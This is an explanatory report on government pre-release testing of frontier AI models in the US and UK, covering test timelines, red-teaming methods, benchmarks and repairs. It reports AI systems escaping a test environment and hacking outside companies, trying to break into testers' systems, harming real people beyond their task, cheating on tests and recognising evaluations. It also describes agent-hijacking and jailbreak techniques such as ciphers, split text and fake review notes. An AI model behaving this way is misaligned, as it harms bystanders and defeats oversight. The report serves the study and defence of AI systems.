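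Others wanted more oversight, including Trump's longtime ally Steve Bannon and more than 60 other conservatives, who had urged him to sign. Some officials or advisers wanted to make the tests mandatory, according to Axios' *Trump dodges AI rules for now with latest executive order*, but Sacks secured a voluntary scheme and the 30-day limit. Some in the industry had wanted only 14 days, according to a summary by the lobbying firm BGR.

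Axios also reports that Sacks and another official pushed for the ban on licensing. They may have, but they did not win it in the final negotiations, because the draft that Trump rejected already contained the ban, word for word. BGR found only two notable differences between the versions. The final one gives testers 30 days instead of 90 and adds the commerce secretary to the list of people to consult. Sean Cooksey, a BGR managing director and former counsel to Vice President Vance, concluded that Sacks had won a delay but "lost the war". That is a fair reading of the text, but the shorter period was a large change for the testers.

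### What fits into 30 days

Suppose a developer delivers a model on Monday 1 March and plans to send it to trusted partners on 31 March. The 30 days include 22 working days. The government has not published a timetable, but a reasonable one might look like this:

| Days | Work |
|---|---|
| 1–5 | Engineers connect the model to a secure system, set up the logs and check that the test software works |
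| 6–12 | Automated tests run day and night, and the NSA compares the scores with its threshold |
| 13–23 | Specialists attack by hand and follow up anything odd in the automated results |
| 24–26 | The testers confirm their findings and brief the developer |
| 27–30 | The developer repairs what it can, and the red team tries again |

The specialists get seven working days to test the model and the developer gets two to fix what they find. Two days may be enough to adjust a filter, but probably not to retrain a model and check that retraining did no other damage. A month is therefore enough to find many problems but not to fix the difficult ones, unless the developer delays the release or continues the repairs while the trusted partners have the model.

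Under a 14-day limit, testing would end on the Sunday after the automated tests, before the specialists had started, and the government would have little more than a score. With 90 days, the testers could go through the whole cycle three times, and the developer could retrain the model between cycles.

But 90 days is a long time in this industry. OpenAI released GPT-5.6 on 9 July 2026 and two GPT-6 models on 22 September, 75 days later. A 90-day review of the GPT-6 models would have had to start before GPT-5.6 was out, when the GPT-6 models might not have been ready to test. Sacks's worry about delay was therefore reasonable, at least for a review of that length. The case against a 30-day review is weaker, because a developer can run its own tests and prepare the launch during the same month.

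The calendar is also limited to hacking. Tests for biological or chemical risks depend on the separate agreements with Commerce and would need their own time and staff.

### Where access fails

Companies may deliver a model too late or change it after the tests. Axios reported that officials at the August briefings encouraged companies to submit models as close to release as possible. Testers then examine nearly the same model that customers will get, but they find any serious problem after the launch date is set. An earlier version leaves more time for repairs, but the developer may keep training it and its abilities may grow. If a new version arrived on day 15 of the calendar above, repeating the automated tests would take until day 21 and use up most of the specialists' time. A sensible compromise would be to test an early version thoroughly, require the developer to list every later change,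 and repeat a sample of the tests on the final version.

Some models never reach the testers. Companies can decline, and those with less advanced systems will probably fall outside the American framework. Leaving out open models, whose weights anyone can download, is harder to defend. An early test would be more valuable for them than for almost any other model, because nobody can recall an open model after a bad result, while the developer of a closed one can withdraw it or add a filter.

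Developers may also be less free to refuse than the order implies. VandeHei (2026), in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*, reported that the NSA examines unreleased models more thoroughly than the public knows and sometimes slows them down, and that the administration has "rejected or pulled back several models". He also reported that officials had asked companies to pause work on mathematics that could help break encryption. Barrett (2026), in *NSA says it isn't slowing AI*, reported that the NSA denies slowing AI and disputes reports of such a request. VandeHei does not identify the models or his sources, so outsiders cannot determine which account is right. If his is, some developers already need something close to permission, under unpublished rules.

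Testing before release also misses how a company uses a model internally before then. The order ties access to the date on which a developer plans to send a model to partners. A company could spend months using the model to write its software and run its experiments before it plans any release. A model can cause harm without being released to the public. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that one of its AI agents had escaped from a testing environment and hacked into the AI company Hugging Face, and Anthropic then said that some of its models had broken into three companies' systems during cybersecurity tests, Rozen reported.

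*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, a proposal from the research organisation GovAI, would deal with this by putting independent evaluators inside the company, with roughly an employee's access to its systems, staff and documents. It recommends that they look first at how the company monitors its internal AI agents, what those agents have permission to do, and whether the models behave as intended. The evaluators would work continuously and publish detailed reports at least every three months. Chief executives of leading developers have committed to hosting such assessments.

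This would give testers access to documents and staff that they lack under most other arrangements, and the company could keep its secrets on its own systems. But evaluators who spend months beside the people they are judging may grow reluctant to embarrass them. The plan would also need many more skilled testers than 30-day reviews do, because each tester would stay at one company instead of moving on to the next.

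### Britain's access depends on Washington

UK AISI also works through voluntary agreements. Microsoft signed one at about the same time as it signed with CAISI. The institute has typically tested models before their release. But OpenAI and Anthropic are American, so the US government can interrupt their arrangements with the institute even when both sides are willing.

In September 2026, the Office of the National Cyber Director asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to give their new models to the British institute until American authorities had tested them, according to a Politico report cited in Kelly (2026), *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*. The models were Claude Opus 5.5 and the two GPT-6 models, which the companies launched on 22 September. A senior US official said that "they’re American companies" and that this had been the policy for every new frontier model. According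 to Kelly, this was the second time within a month that Anthropic had declined to submit a model to the institute.

The White House wanted to make sure US systems were secure before OpenAI and Anthropic shared the models with partners, according to Reuters' *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026). The aim is reasonable, but it is hard to see how keeping the models from a friendly government's testers would serve it when the companies were about to sell the same models to the public.

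The administration reversed the request less than three weeks later, according to a Telegraph report carried in The Straits Times as *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026). The episode exposed a weakness that extra money for UK AISI cannot fix. If British testers have to wait until the Americans finish, they will get a model just before or after its launch. Testing at the same time would avoid this delay, and each team could catch mistakes the other missed. The June order could make the institute's access more secure if foreign governments can qualify as trusted partners, but Axios reported in August that it was unclear whether any could.

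## How tests are run and what they have found

Once testers have a model, they must turn a general worry about it, such as whether it could help someone attack a power company, into a task they can score. Then they must decide how much danger the score implies. Most disputes over government test results are about the choices testers make in these two steps.

### One test from start to finish

A test starts with a threat scenario, which sets out who the attacker is, what they want and what they lack. Suppose a criminal gang wants to shut down an electricity supplier and demand a ransom. The gang has money and patience but nobody who can break into a well-run network, so the testers need to know whether a model could carry out the whole attack alone. If the gang already had expert hackers, the testers would ask how much faster the model made those hackers.

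Testers can't attack a real supplier's network, so they build a *cyber range*, a simulated network with a goal such as taking over a particular machine. Success is easy to define, and testers can count how many stages the model completes before it gets stuck. Tests for biological and chemical weapons are harder to design because nobody can safely let a model finish the task. Testers usually ask the model about the difficult steps instead, which measures its knowledge and advice but not whether it could complete an attack.

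Next, the testers try to draw out the model's full ability, which they call *elicitation*. They ask for a version of the model with reduced safeguards, connect it to the software a human hacker would use, and let it work for a long time. Longer runs can produce better results. According to a summary of UK AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* (2026), this Anthropic model's results kept improving up to the testers' limit of 100 million tokens (the small pieces of text that a model reads and writes).

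The testers then attack the safeguards by trying to get the same help from the product as sold. The most useful result is how much time and skill it takes to get past the refusals and filters, and whether a method that works for one request also works for others. Reporting only that a bypass exists is much less informative, because one that anyone could find in five minutes is a different problem from one that takes specialists a week.

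Models can cheat on tests by finding the answer stored somewhere in the test or by satisfying the scoring program without doing the task. UK AISI uses a monitor to look for cheating and treats the rates it finds as lower bounds, because the monitor misses some cases. In one cyber test, which a setup mistake had made impossible to solve, a model wrote and ran code on an outside internet service to try to get into the institute's own testing systems. The attempt set off a security alert but did no damage. When a model gives advice on weapons, an expert rather than a program usually has to judge whether the advice would work.

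Finally, the testers need a baseline. A model that completes 40% of the tasks is alarming if last year's model completed 5%, but much less so if a free hacking tool completes 60%. Depending on the scenario, the right comparison might be an older model, a human expert, or a beginner with a search engine.

### What repeated attempts can prove

Suppose each attempt to get past a safeguard succeeds with probability *p*, and the attempts are independent, so that the result of one doesn't change the chances of the next. All *k* attempts fail with probability (1 − *p*)^*k*. At least one therefore succeeds with probability

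1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*.

If a safeguard stops nine attempts in ten (*p* = 0.1), someone who makes 25 independent attempts (*k* = 25) has about a 93% chance of getting past it at least once (1 − 0.9^25).

The same reasoning limits what a test with no failures can prove. Suppose testers make 300 independent attempts and the safeguard holds every time. If its true failure rate were 1%, the chance of this would be 0.99^300, or about 5%. The testers can therefore say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 1%, but they can't say that it is zero. At a failure rate of 1%, a million similar requests would produce about 10,000 dangerous answers. The testers would need about 3,000 attempts without a failure to lower the limit to 0.1%.

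Real attempts are seldom independent. An attacker learns from each refusal, so the tenth attempt may be much more likely to succeed than the first. But a filter that recognises the subject of a question may block every version of it, and the developer may close the account after the fifth try. Once somebody posts a working method online, thousands of people can use it, although each of them would probably have failed alone.

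The formula can therefore be wrong in either direction. The limit from 300 clean attempts also applies only to attacks like those the testers tried. If all 300 were variations on one trick, the testers have learned almost nothing about a different trick.

### The 2025 study of hijacked agents

CAISI's *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, a small American study from January 2025, shows how much a test result can depend on the attackers. The model it tested is long out of date, but the paper describes the method in unusual detail. In *agent hijacking*, an attacker hides instructions in an email, file or website that an AI agent will read while working for someone else. The agent may follow the hidden instructions because it receives the outside material together with its user's instructions and can't reliably tell them apart.

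The American testers used AgentDojo, a free set of tests from researchers at ETH Zurich, a Swiss university. It puts an agent in simulated settings for office work, travel, messaging and banking. In each test, the agent has a legitimate task but comes across text written to make it do something harmful. The hijack succeeds if the agent completes the harmful task.

The testers spent several days fixing bugs and adding tests for more serious harms, including running an attacker's program, stealing a user's files in bulk and sending tailored phishing emails. They often got the agent to do all three. The agent ran on an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, one of the models that had best resisted AgentDojo's standard attacks.

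The strongest of those standard attacks succeeded 11% of the time. American and British red-teamers then worked together to develop new attacks for this model, using a random selection of the office tasks. They measured the results on office tasks they had held back, so that they could not fit an attack to the test tasks. The best new attack succeeded 81% of the time. The new attacks also worked in the other three settings, although the team had not designed them for those.

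The 11% figure was low mostly because the attacks were old, and the developer may have known about them and trained against them. Anyone who saw only that figure would have thought the model fairly safe. A fixed public test becomes a less useful measure of security once developers can prepare for it, so a government has to keep paying people to invent new attacks.

The testers also repeated attacks on five harmful tasks. The average success rate rose from 57% with one attempt to 80% with 25. If every attempt at every task had independently had a 57% chance of success, at least one of the 25 attempts at each task would almost certainly have succeeded.

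Differences between the tasks could explain this. If four of the tasks each succeeded 71% of the time and the fifth never did, the average for one attempt would be 57%. After 25 attempts, the first four would almost certainly have succeeded at least once and the fifth still wouldn't have, so the average would be 80%. These rates are invented, but CAISI did find large differences between tasks. Getting the agent to run a malicious program often worked, while a longer plot to steal files, delete them and demand a ransom seldom did. An average can therefore hide both a task that nearly always succeeds and one that the model nearly always resists.

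### The DeepSeek evaluations

CAISI has published more about Chinese models than about unreleased American ones, partly because anyone can download the Chinese models and CAISI doesn't need the developer's agreement to test them. In 2025 it evaluated models from DeepSeek, a Chinese developer. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* reported that they trailed American models in performance, cost, security and adoption, and raised concerns about censorship. NIST later added that agents running on DeepSeek's models remained more vulnerable to hijacking than those on leading American models.

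The centre tested a newer model, DeepSeek V4 Pro, in April 2026 and called it the most capable Chinese model it had evaluated. It used nine benchmarks in five fields. This table gives the share of tasks that V4 Pro and two American models solved, according to CAISI:

| Benchmark | What it tests | GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.6 | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CTF-Archive-Diamond | Hacking puzzles | 71% | 46% | 32% |
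| SWE-Bench Verified | Software repairs | 81% | 79% | 74% |
| PortBench | Moving programs to another language | 78% | 60% | 44% |
| FrontierScience | Expert science problems | 79% | 72% | 74% |
| GPQA-Diamond | Graduate science questions | 96% | 91% | 90% |
| ARC-AGI-2 | Abstract puzzles | 79% | 63% | 46% |
| OTIS-AIME-2025 | Competition mathematics | 100% | 92% | 97% |
| PUMaC 2024 | Competition mathematics | 96% | 95% | 96% |
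| SMT 2025 | Competition mathematics | 99% | 94% | 96% |

The centre combined the scores using a method borrowed from school exams. The method gives each model an ability, θ, and each task a difficulty, δ. The probability that the model solves the task is σ(θ − δ), where σ is the S-shaped function 1/(1 + e^−x). A model whose ability equals the task's difficulty has a 50% chance of solving it, and the chance rises with ability. The centre then converted ability to a scale on which 200 extra points triple the odds of success.

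V4 Pro scored 800 on this scale, Opus 4.6 scored 999 and GPT-5.5 scored 1260. On a task that V4 Pro solves half the time, Opus 4.6 would therefore succeed about 75% of the time and GPT-5.5 about 93%. The centre concluded that V4 Pro was about eight months behind the leading American models and performed much like GPT-5. V4 Pro looked only about two months behind on the benchmarks that DeepSeek had chosen to report.

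### Is the comparison tilted?

There is good reason to suspect that commercial interests may have influenced the centre's 2025 evaluation. The centre belongs to a department that promotes American business, and its instructions include assessing foreign AI. The evaluation also covers adoption alongside security, which seems odd. Having fewer users doesn't make a model more dangerous, so the adoption finding belongs in a report on trade.

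The result also depends on the choice of benchmarks. V4 Pro trailed GPT-5.5 by 33 to 39 percentage points on hacking puzzles, program conversion and abstract puzzles, but by no more than seven points on the other six benchmarks. The centre built the hacking and program conversion benchmarks itself and has not published the program conversion one. It weights each field equally, so the hacking puzzles alone count for a fifth of the total, and it estimated V4 Pro's score on them from only some of the tasks.

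However, the centre took sensible precautions. It chose its benchmarks before it saw the results, gave the models the same token budgets and used DeepSeek's recommended settings. It also reproduced DeepSeek's own result on one science benchmark to check that it had set the model up properly. Private tests also have an advantage, because a developer can't train on questions it has never seen. The mathematics benchmarks could not show much of a gap, because every model in the table scored over 90%.

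The centre also compared V4 Pro's costs with those of GPT-5.4 mini, the only American model it judged close enough in ability and price. V4 Pro was cheaper on five of the seven benchmarks the centre could compare, with costs ranging from 53% lower to 41% higher.

UK AISI found that V4 Pro and GLM-5.2, another Chinese model, had about the same cyber abilities as leading closed models from four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025, it had measured a gap of six to ten months. UK AISI's estimate covers only cyber, so it does not directly contradict the American estimate of eight months, but it suggests that the lead may be shorter in cyber, where a short lead is most worrying.

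V4 Pro does seem to have been behind, but "eight months" is best read as a rough average that depends on the choice of tests. Even a rough estimate is useful to defenders. If a closed American model can break into a certain kind of network today, they may have four to eight months before anyone can download a model that does the same and run it without the developer's filters. The public may see fewer such comparisons, because the centre has reportedly been ordered to stop publishing on the leading models.

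### Britain's hardest hacking test

UK AISI recently tested whether a model could break into Zero Energy, a simulated company network, without human help. Builders of such test networks, known as cyber ranges, often plant a weakness for the attacker to find, so a model can succeed partly by looking for the intended solution. Zero Energy has no deliberately planted way in, according to AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), and it went through a security review like one a careful company might carry out.

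OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its attempts. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 11, and an unrelated technical fault stopped the twelfth. The older GPT-5.6 Sol, which the institute included for comparison, failed every time, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026).

GPT-6.2 Astra broke into this network in all 12 attempts. Assuming the attempts were independent, the institute can be 95% confident that the model's true success rate is at least 78%, because a model with a 78% success rate would succeed 12 times in a row only about 5% of the time (0.78^12).

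The result does not transfer directly to a real company. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) points out that OpenAI's cyber safeguards were off, that no security team was watching the network, and that a setup error gave the model a head start. The error weakens the result but probably doesn't fully explain it. If GPT-5.6 Sol had the same head start, that advantage was not enough by itself. The missing security team matters more, because a real defender might notice the intrusion in the first hour and disconnect the machine.

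Still, the fastest attack took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost an estimated $50 in computing. At that price, a criminal could afford failed attacks on hundreds of companies. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre, which advises on defence, responded that organisations need to reassess their resilience now (Constantin, 2026, *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*).

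Earlier in the year, the institute had been much less sure about Mythos Preview. According to Quinn's *Is Mythos as Dangerous as Anthropic Claims?*, the model clearly improved on its predecessors, but the institute could not determine whether it could attack well-defended systems. The earlier ranges had no active defenders, no defensive software and no penalty for setting off alarms. Zero Energy partly addresses this gap, since its designers tried to make the network secure. The next useful test would include people or software actively defending the network.

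Such tests can also cause harm. In August 2026 UK AISI reported that AI agents in a cyber test had taken sustained action against real people that went beyond their task. The testers had given the agents internet access because a real attacker would have it. The institute paused its riskiest cyber tests. With help from the National Cyber Security Centre, it restricted internet access, began monitoring tests as they ran and reconsidered how it designs them. It was ready to resume most of its testing by the start of October, according to its *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026).

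These precautions can lead testers to underestimate the ability that made the precautions necessary. A model cut off from the internet can't hurt a bystander, but it may also perform worse than it would for a criminal who left it connected.

### The GAO's covert tests

In spring 2026 the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates for Congress, tested the four most widely used chatbots, ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok, without the developers' help. Senator Maggie Hassan had requested the study, which the GAO released in November. Investigators consulted experts and chose two scenarios, a homemade bomb meant to kill many people and an attack on the electrical grid. They then randomly assigned two chatbots to each scenario (Bot Mutiny, *GAO Says ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok Each Produced Feasible Attack Plans*, 2026).

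All four services produced a plan that the investigators judged feasible, each in less than 12 hours. In every case the service refused requests, removed information or suspended accounts, but the investigators got around these safeguards with common techniques. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* states that the investigators checked the plans through research, surveillance and interviews with experts. One of those experts commanded a bomb squad, according to ABC News' *AI models used to plan 'viable' attack plots in test despite safeguards* (2026).

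The GAO deserves credit for testing how models respond to someone who asks for help with terrorism, which other offices seem to have neglected. The June executive order concerns cyber abilities, and CAISI's agreements with developers cover cyber, biological and chemical risks, though a terrorist is at least as likely to want a bomb as a virus. The Combating Terrorism Center's *Guardrails Under Test* found no apparent plan to measure leading models' responses to such requests systematically.

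Covert testing also has advantages. The developers could not refuse, choose a convenient date or give the testers special treatment. The investigators faced the whole product, including the account checks, as a member of the public would. They needed no secret access or unusual methods, so their success is strong evidence that a determined customer could have done the same that spring.

But the GAO's investigators tested each service only once. One success in one attempt rules out, with 95% confidence, only a true success rate below 5%. Each attempt could also include many hours of requests, so the result doesn't show how often a single request gets through. Kevin Walsh, who directs the GAO's audits of computer security, acknowledged that this was "our single test of each of these companies" but said that the safeguards had failed. The GAO's written report says that the safeguards triggered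 and investigators then circumvented them, and that the sample was not statistically significant, according to The Stochastic Parrot's *GAO's Chatbots Produced Attack Plans* (2026), an automated comparison of the press coverage.

The word "failed" is fair if safeguards are meant to stop a patient attacker. Safeguards can also be worthwhile if they stop the many people who give up after one refusal, but the GAO did not test whether they do. Its investigators also could not tell whether a refusal came from the model or from a separate filter, or measure what each model could do without its safeguards. A developer would need those details to repair the safeguards well.

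The GAO sensibly withheld details that could help an attacker. It also did not disclose which service had produced which plan, so customers can't tell whether one chatbot was much easier to exploit than another. The companies told the GAO that they had improved their models and safeguards since the tests, but only a second round of tests could show whether the same methods still work.

### How much does a dangerous answer add?

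Much of what a chatbot says about weapons is already in books or on websites. The GAO acknowledged that the information from its own tests "wasn't new", but found that the chatbot services assembled it into workable plans within hours instead of weeks or months. Sceptics can reasonably ask whether a few weeks of reading would deter someone willing to carry out an attack.

Some attackers would probably fail without a chatbot, because plans that take months give them more time to lose interest, make mistakes or attract police attention. A chatbot can also correct a misunderstanding that a book would not. But the GAO had no comparison group working on the same scenarios with only a search engine, so its results can't show how much time the chatbots saved or how many people would have failed without them.

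A controlled trial could measure how much a model helps beginners with dangerous laboratory work. Suppose testers give 80 beginners a harmless task that requires similar skills. Forty can use only the internet, and 4 succeed. The other 40 can also use a model with reduced safeguards, and 12 succeed. The success rate is 10% without the model and 30% with it, but with groups this small, the true increase could plausibly be anywhere from about 3 to 37 percentage points. Halving that range would require about four times as many people, so trials of this kind are slow and expensive.

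The objection is much weaker for hacking. Hacking manuals are public too, but they only explain how to break into a company. In the Zero Energy test, the model did the work itself, overnight and for $50. It should therefore be compared with skilled human hackers, who are expensive and scarce, and on both counts it seems to offer a criminal a great deal.

### Models that recognise a test

A model may also behave differently when it realises that it is being tested, which UK AISI calls *evaluation awareness*. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that, in 96% of cases when the institute tested a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2, the model considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation (a test of whether it behaves as intended). Suspicion alone doesn't prove that a model changed its behaviour. A model that voices the same suspicion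 during ordinary work may not be able to distinguish that work from a test.

When models can recognise tests, reassuring results are affected far more than alarming ones. GPT-6.2 Astra could not have broken into Zero Energy 12 times without the ability to do so, whatever it believed about the network. But a model that fails a hacking task may have held back, and one that turns down a chance to sabotage its user's work may have done so because it suspected a test. Running more trials doesn't help, because even 300 clean results are weak evidence if the model recognised all 300 as tests.

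Testers can make the setting more realistic, and UK AISI has built a tool that imitates the conditions in which people use a model. Testers can also read the model's written reasoning for signs of suspicion, but this may become less dependable. In pre-release tests, UK AISI has found that several of the properties that let people monitor AI systems are weakening.

Covert testing can make an official test harder for a model to recognise. The GAO's investigators, for example, used the same services as everyone else. An office could regularly test safeguards this way, using ordinary accounts and requests that resemble those of real customers. It couldn't covertly test an unreleased model or one with its safeguards removed, because a developer has to supply such models.

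## Turning findings into defences

A finding improves security only after someone fixes the weakness. Developers have sometimes fixed their own products very quickly, but repairs to everyone else's software are going much worse because AI models now find flaws faster than people can fix them.

### From report to retest

Suppose a tester finds that a chatbot refuses a dangerous question in plain English but answers it when it is written in a cipher that replaces each letter with the one three places later in the alphabet. The tester sends the developer the exact text, the version of the model, its settings, and the number of attempts and successes.

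The blue team then tries to reproduce the attack. Chatbots vary their answers, so a few failed tries prove little. If the attack works 5% of the time, engineers who try it ten times have about a 60% chance of seeing only refusals (0.95^10), and they may wrongly dismiss the report.

Once they have reproduced the attack, they look for the part that failed. The model may have learned to refuse only plain language, or a filter may have been unable to read the cipher. The simplest repair is a rule that decodes this cipher and checks the result. An engineer could write it in an afternoon, and it would block the original attack. But there are 25 ciphers of this type, each shifting the letters by a different number of places, and the rule covers only one, so an attacker could get through by using a different shift.

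A better repair addresses what the attacks have in common, for example by training the filter on many kinds of disguised text. This takes longer, and a filter that treats all disguised text as suspect may also block harmless puzzles. Almost any repair will stop the original attack, so the red team has to retest with new variants that the blue team has not seen. It also has to test harmless requests that look similar, to check whether the filter blocks them.

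### A nuclear filter built from secret knowledge

In April 2024 the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of the US Energy Department responsible for nuclear weapons, began red-teaming Anthropic's Claude models. Axios' *Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info* (2024) reports that the tests took place in a top-secret environment, which Anthropic believed was a first for a frontier model. After a year of testing, both wanted to build a defence together, but the NNSA had to protect classified information and Anthropic had to protect its users' conversations.

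The NNSA dealt with the first problem by writing a list of risk indicators, signs that distinguish a conversation about building a weapon from one about nuclear energy, medicine or policy. It kept the list at a classification level that Anthropic's staff could access. An indicator can mark a line of questioning as suspicious without giving the right answer or explaining why the question matters. The agency could therefore share its experts' judgement without revealing weapons designs.

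Anthropic used the list to build a classifier, a program that sorts conversations into worrying and harmless ones. FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk* reported that the company generated more than 300 artificial prompts to test it, instead of using real conversations, to protect privacy. Anthropic based the prompts on examples from the NNSA and sent the classifier's results to the agency, which checked them against the correct labels. Anthropic then adjusted the classifier and repeated the process.

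In August 2025 Anthropic reported that the classifier had detected 94.8% of the prompts about nuclear weapons, with no false alarms, and had labelled 96.2% of all the prompts correctly. Its mistakes were therefore all missed weapons prompts, which made up 5.2% of the weapons prompts and 3.8% of the whole set. This implies that about 73% of the set was weapons prompts, leaving only about 80 harmless prompts out of 300. Finding no false alarms among 80 prompts is compatible with a true false-alarm rate of nearly 4%.

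Dangerous conversations are far rarer among real users. Suppose a million people ask about nuclear subjects and 100 of them want to build a weapon. The classifier would catch about 95 of them. With a false-alarm rate of 0.1%, it would also flag about 1,000 innocent people, so fewer than one in ten of those flagged would want to build a weapon.

The classifier raised false alarms when Anthropic began running it on part of Claude's traffic. After events in the Middle East put nuclear weapons in the news, it flagged conversations in which people were only discussing the news. Another tool, which summarises several flagged conversations together, correctly identified these as harmless. The classifier also caught some of Anthropic's red-teamers, who did not know it was running. Anthropic gave no detection or false-alarm rates for real traffic.

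The 94.8% also comes from what Anthropic called clear examples, so it does not measure how well the classifier detects disguised questions. A weapons project would require many questions, which gives the classifier many chances to flag one, but a disguise that works once will probably work again.

The method may matter more than these early numbers. Anthropic planned to share it with other developers through an industry body, the Frontier Model Forum. Developers could share indicators and artificial prompts about chemical weapons in the same way.

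### What British and American testers found in 2025

In September 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic each described what CAISI and UK AISI had found in their products. The companies had an interest in showing that voluntary testing works, but both accounts included some embarrassing details.

CAISI attacked ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that uses a computer and browses the web for its user. The testers used ChatGPT Agent itself to help find two flaws, which they at first thought useless because other protections stood in the way. They then combined the flaws with an agent hijacking attack, and the combination worked about half the time. Under certain circumstances, an attacker could have controlled the computer systems that the agent could reach in that session and impersonated the user on other websites the user had logged in to. OpenAI fixed the problem within one business day, according to its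 *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025).

The repair was probably quick because the attack relied partly on ordinary software flaws, which engineers can find in the code and remove. Fixing those flaws would have stopped the whole attack, even if the agent could still follow hidden instructions, a weakness that is much harder to fix. CAISI had studied the product before its release but attacked the released version, so customers were presumably already using it before the flaws were fixed.

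UK AISI began work on OpenAI's safeguards against biological misuse in May 2025. The company gave it prototypes of those safeguards, models with reduced safeguards, internal policy guidance, and the written reasoning of the models that monitor conversations. The testers could also turn off some protections to attack others separately.

The institute was looking for *universal jailbreaks*, single methods that get a model to answer a wide range of forbidden questions. Its testers met with OpenAI's engineers about once a week and attacked each new version after the engineers had strengthened it. OpenAI received more than a dozen detailed reports, which led it to change the product's code, change how it enforced its rules, and retrain its classifiers. One group of flaws came from the product's settings, which allowed harmful material in or out without triggering moderation, so a better classifier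 would not have fixed them.

By the end, UK AISI could still find universal jailbreaks, but doing so took sophisticated techniques and set off many warnings. OpenAI had disabled account bans for the testers. An ordinary attacker who triggered that many warnings would probably have lost the account, though an attacker with dozens of accounts might have lasted longer.

According to OpenAI, UK AISI believes that the safeguards became substantially stronger. In *How we're working with frontier AI developers to improve model security*, the institute confirms the work and credits the deep access, but gives no measurements. Neither organisation gave attack success rates from before and after the repairs, so outsiders cannot tell how much the safeguards improved.

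Both offices also attacked several versions of Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers, which are filters against jailbreaks. In one attack, the testers evaded the filter by adding a note falsely claiming that a human had reviewed the material. Anthropic patched that weakness. The testers also used ciphers and split harmful text into innocent-looking pieces. When they found a universal jailbreak that encoded the harmful exchange, Anthropic redesigned its safeguards to deal with the whole class of attacks instead of patching only that one (Anthropic, *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI*, 2025).

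Continuing access let the testers learn the filters well enough to design attacks for them, and then attack the repaired versions. As they worked, Anthropic also showed them the classifier's scores, which outsiders don't see, so they could tell when a failed attempt had nearly succeeded and improve it. The government teams built an automated system that refined attacks step by step and turned a weak jailbreak into an effective universal one. Both companies concluded that long collaborations uncover more than one-off evaluations.

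### Project Glasswing

In April 2026 Anthropic began giving Claude Mythos Preview to selected organisations so they could find and fix flaws in important software before attackers had equally capable models. This programme, Project Glasswing, had about 50 partners by May and then added roughly 150 organisations in more than 15 countries, according to the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry group.

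Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reported that the company and its partners found more than ten thousand serious flaws in the project's first weeks. Anthropic said that progress was now limited by verifying, disclosing and patching flaws rather than by finding them. By 22 May it had reported 1,596 flaws to the maintainers of open-source software, which anyone can read and reuse. Anthropic and its partners counted 97 confirmed patches, about 6% of the flaws reported to maintainers.

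The gap has since widened. In November the security company VulnCheck counted 37,966 findings that Anthropic had reported, of which 217 were marked as fixed. Anthropic had reported nearly 12,000 more findings since September, but the number marked as fixed had risen by only 15, according to VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026).

The true number of fixes is probably higher. VulnCheck also traced 442 entries in CVE, the public catalogue of software flaws, to Anthropic, and software makers usually wait for a patch before publishing an entry. Partners may have fixed flaws in their own products without reporting it. But even if the number were ten times as high, more than 90% of the findings would still be unfixed.

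Some of these findings are not worth fixing. VulnCheck counted 1,654 duplicates and 419 that Anthropic had withdrawn. The maintainers of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, rejected 19 of 34 published reports from Anthropic's OSS Scanner, which sends a model's findings to maintainers without a human check. Kovacs (2026) reported in *Anthropic Fast-Tracks AI Bug Reports to OSS Maintainers* that projects have to opt in. This is fairer than sending unwanted reports, but it leaves the checking to maintainers, many of whom are volunteers.

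The security expert Bruce Schneier complained that almost none of the flaws had been patched and that Anthropic was asking the public to trust it while withholding details (Schneier, in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*). Anthropic has good reason to keep the details of unpatched flaws secret, but it could still publish how many serious flaws remain unpatched and for how long. That would help outsiders judge the programme without helping attackers.

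Anthropic said in June that it would gradually shift its support from finding flaws to disclosing and fixing them. AI can both find flaws and write patches, and the US government has encouraged this through a prize competition, the AI Cyber Challenge. Someone still has to check that a patch works and persuade thousands of organisations to install it.

### Gold Eagle, the government's clearinghouse

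The US government has its own plan for this backlog. Executive Order 14409 required the Treasury to form a clearinghouse for software flaws within 30 days, and the White House (2026) announced it as Gold Eagle in mid-July. The clearinghouse receives reports through VINCE, a system that Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute runs. Software analyses and ranks the reports, then passes them to the institute's CERT Coordination Center, whose analysts can work with the makers of the affected products. Gold Eagle is also meant to help companies that run critical infrastructure decide which patches to install first.

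Participation in Gold Eagle is voluntary. The initiative coordinates repairs but does not direct companies to make them, according to SC Media's *White House launches AI-backed Gold Eagle initiative for cybersecurity vulnerability coordination* (2026).

Cybersecurity Dive's *AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse faces deep skepticism, major challenges* (2026) found that experts disagree about whether the clearinghouse is needed. Alex Stamos, chief security officer at the AI security company Corridor, said private companies were already doing the job well. Dan Lorenc, who runs the software security company Chainguard, saw an important role for government in telling people about a flaw and what to do about it. This part of the plan drew the most support. Officials may know which industries foreign hackers are targeting, and a software company usually does not.

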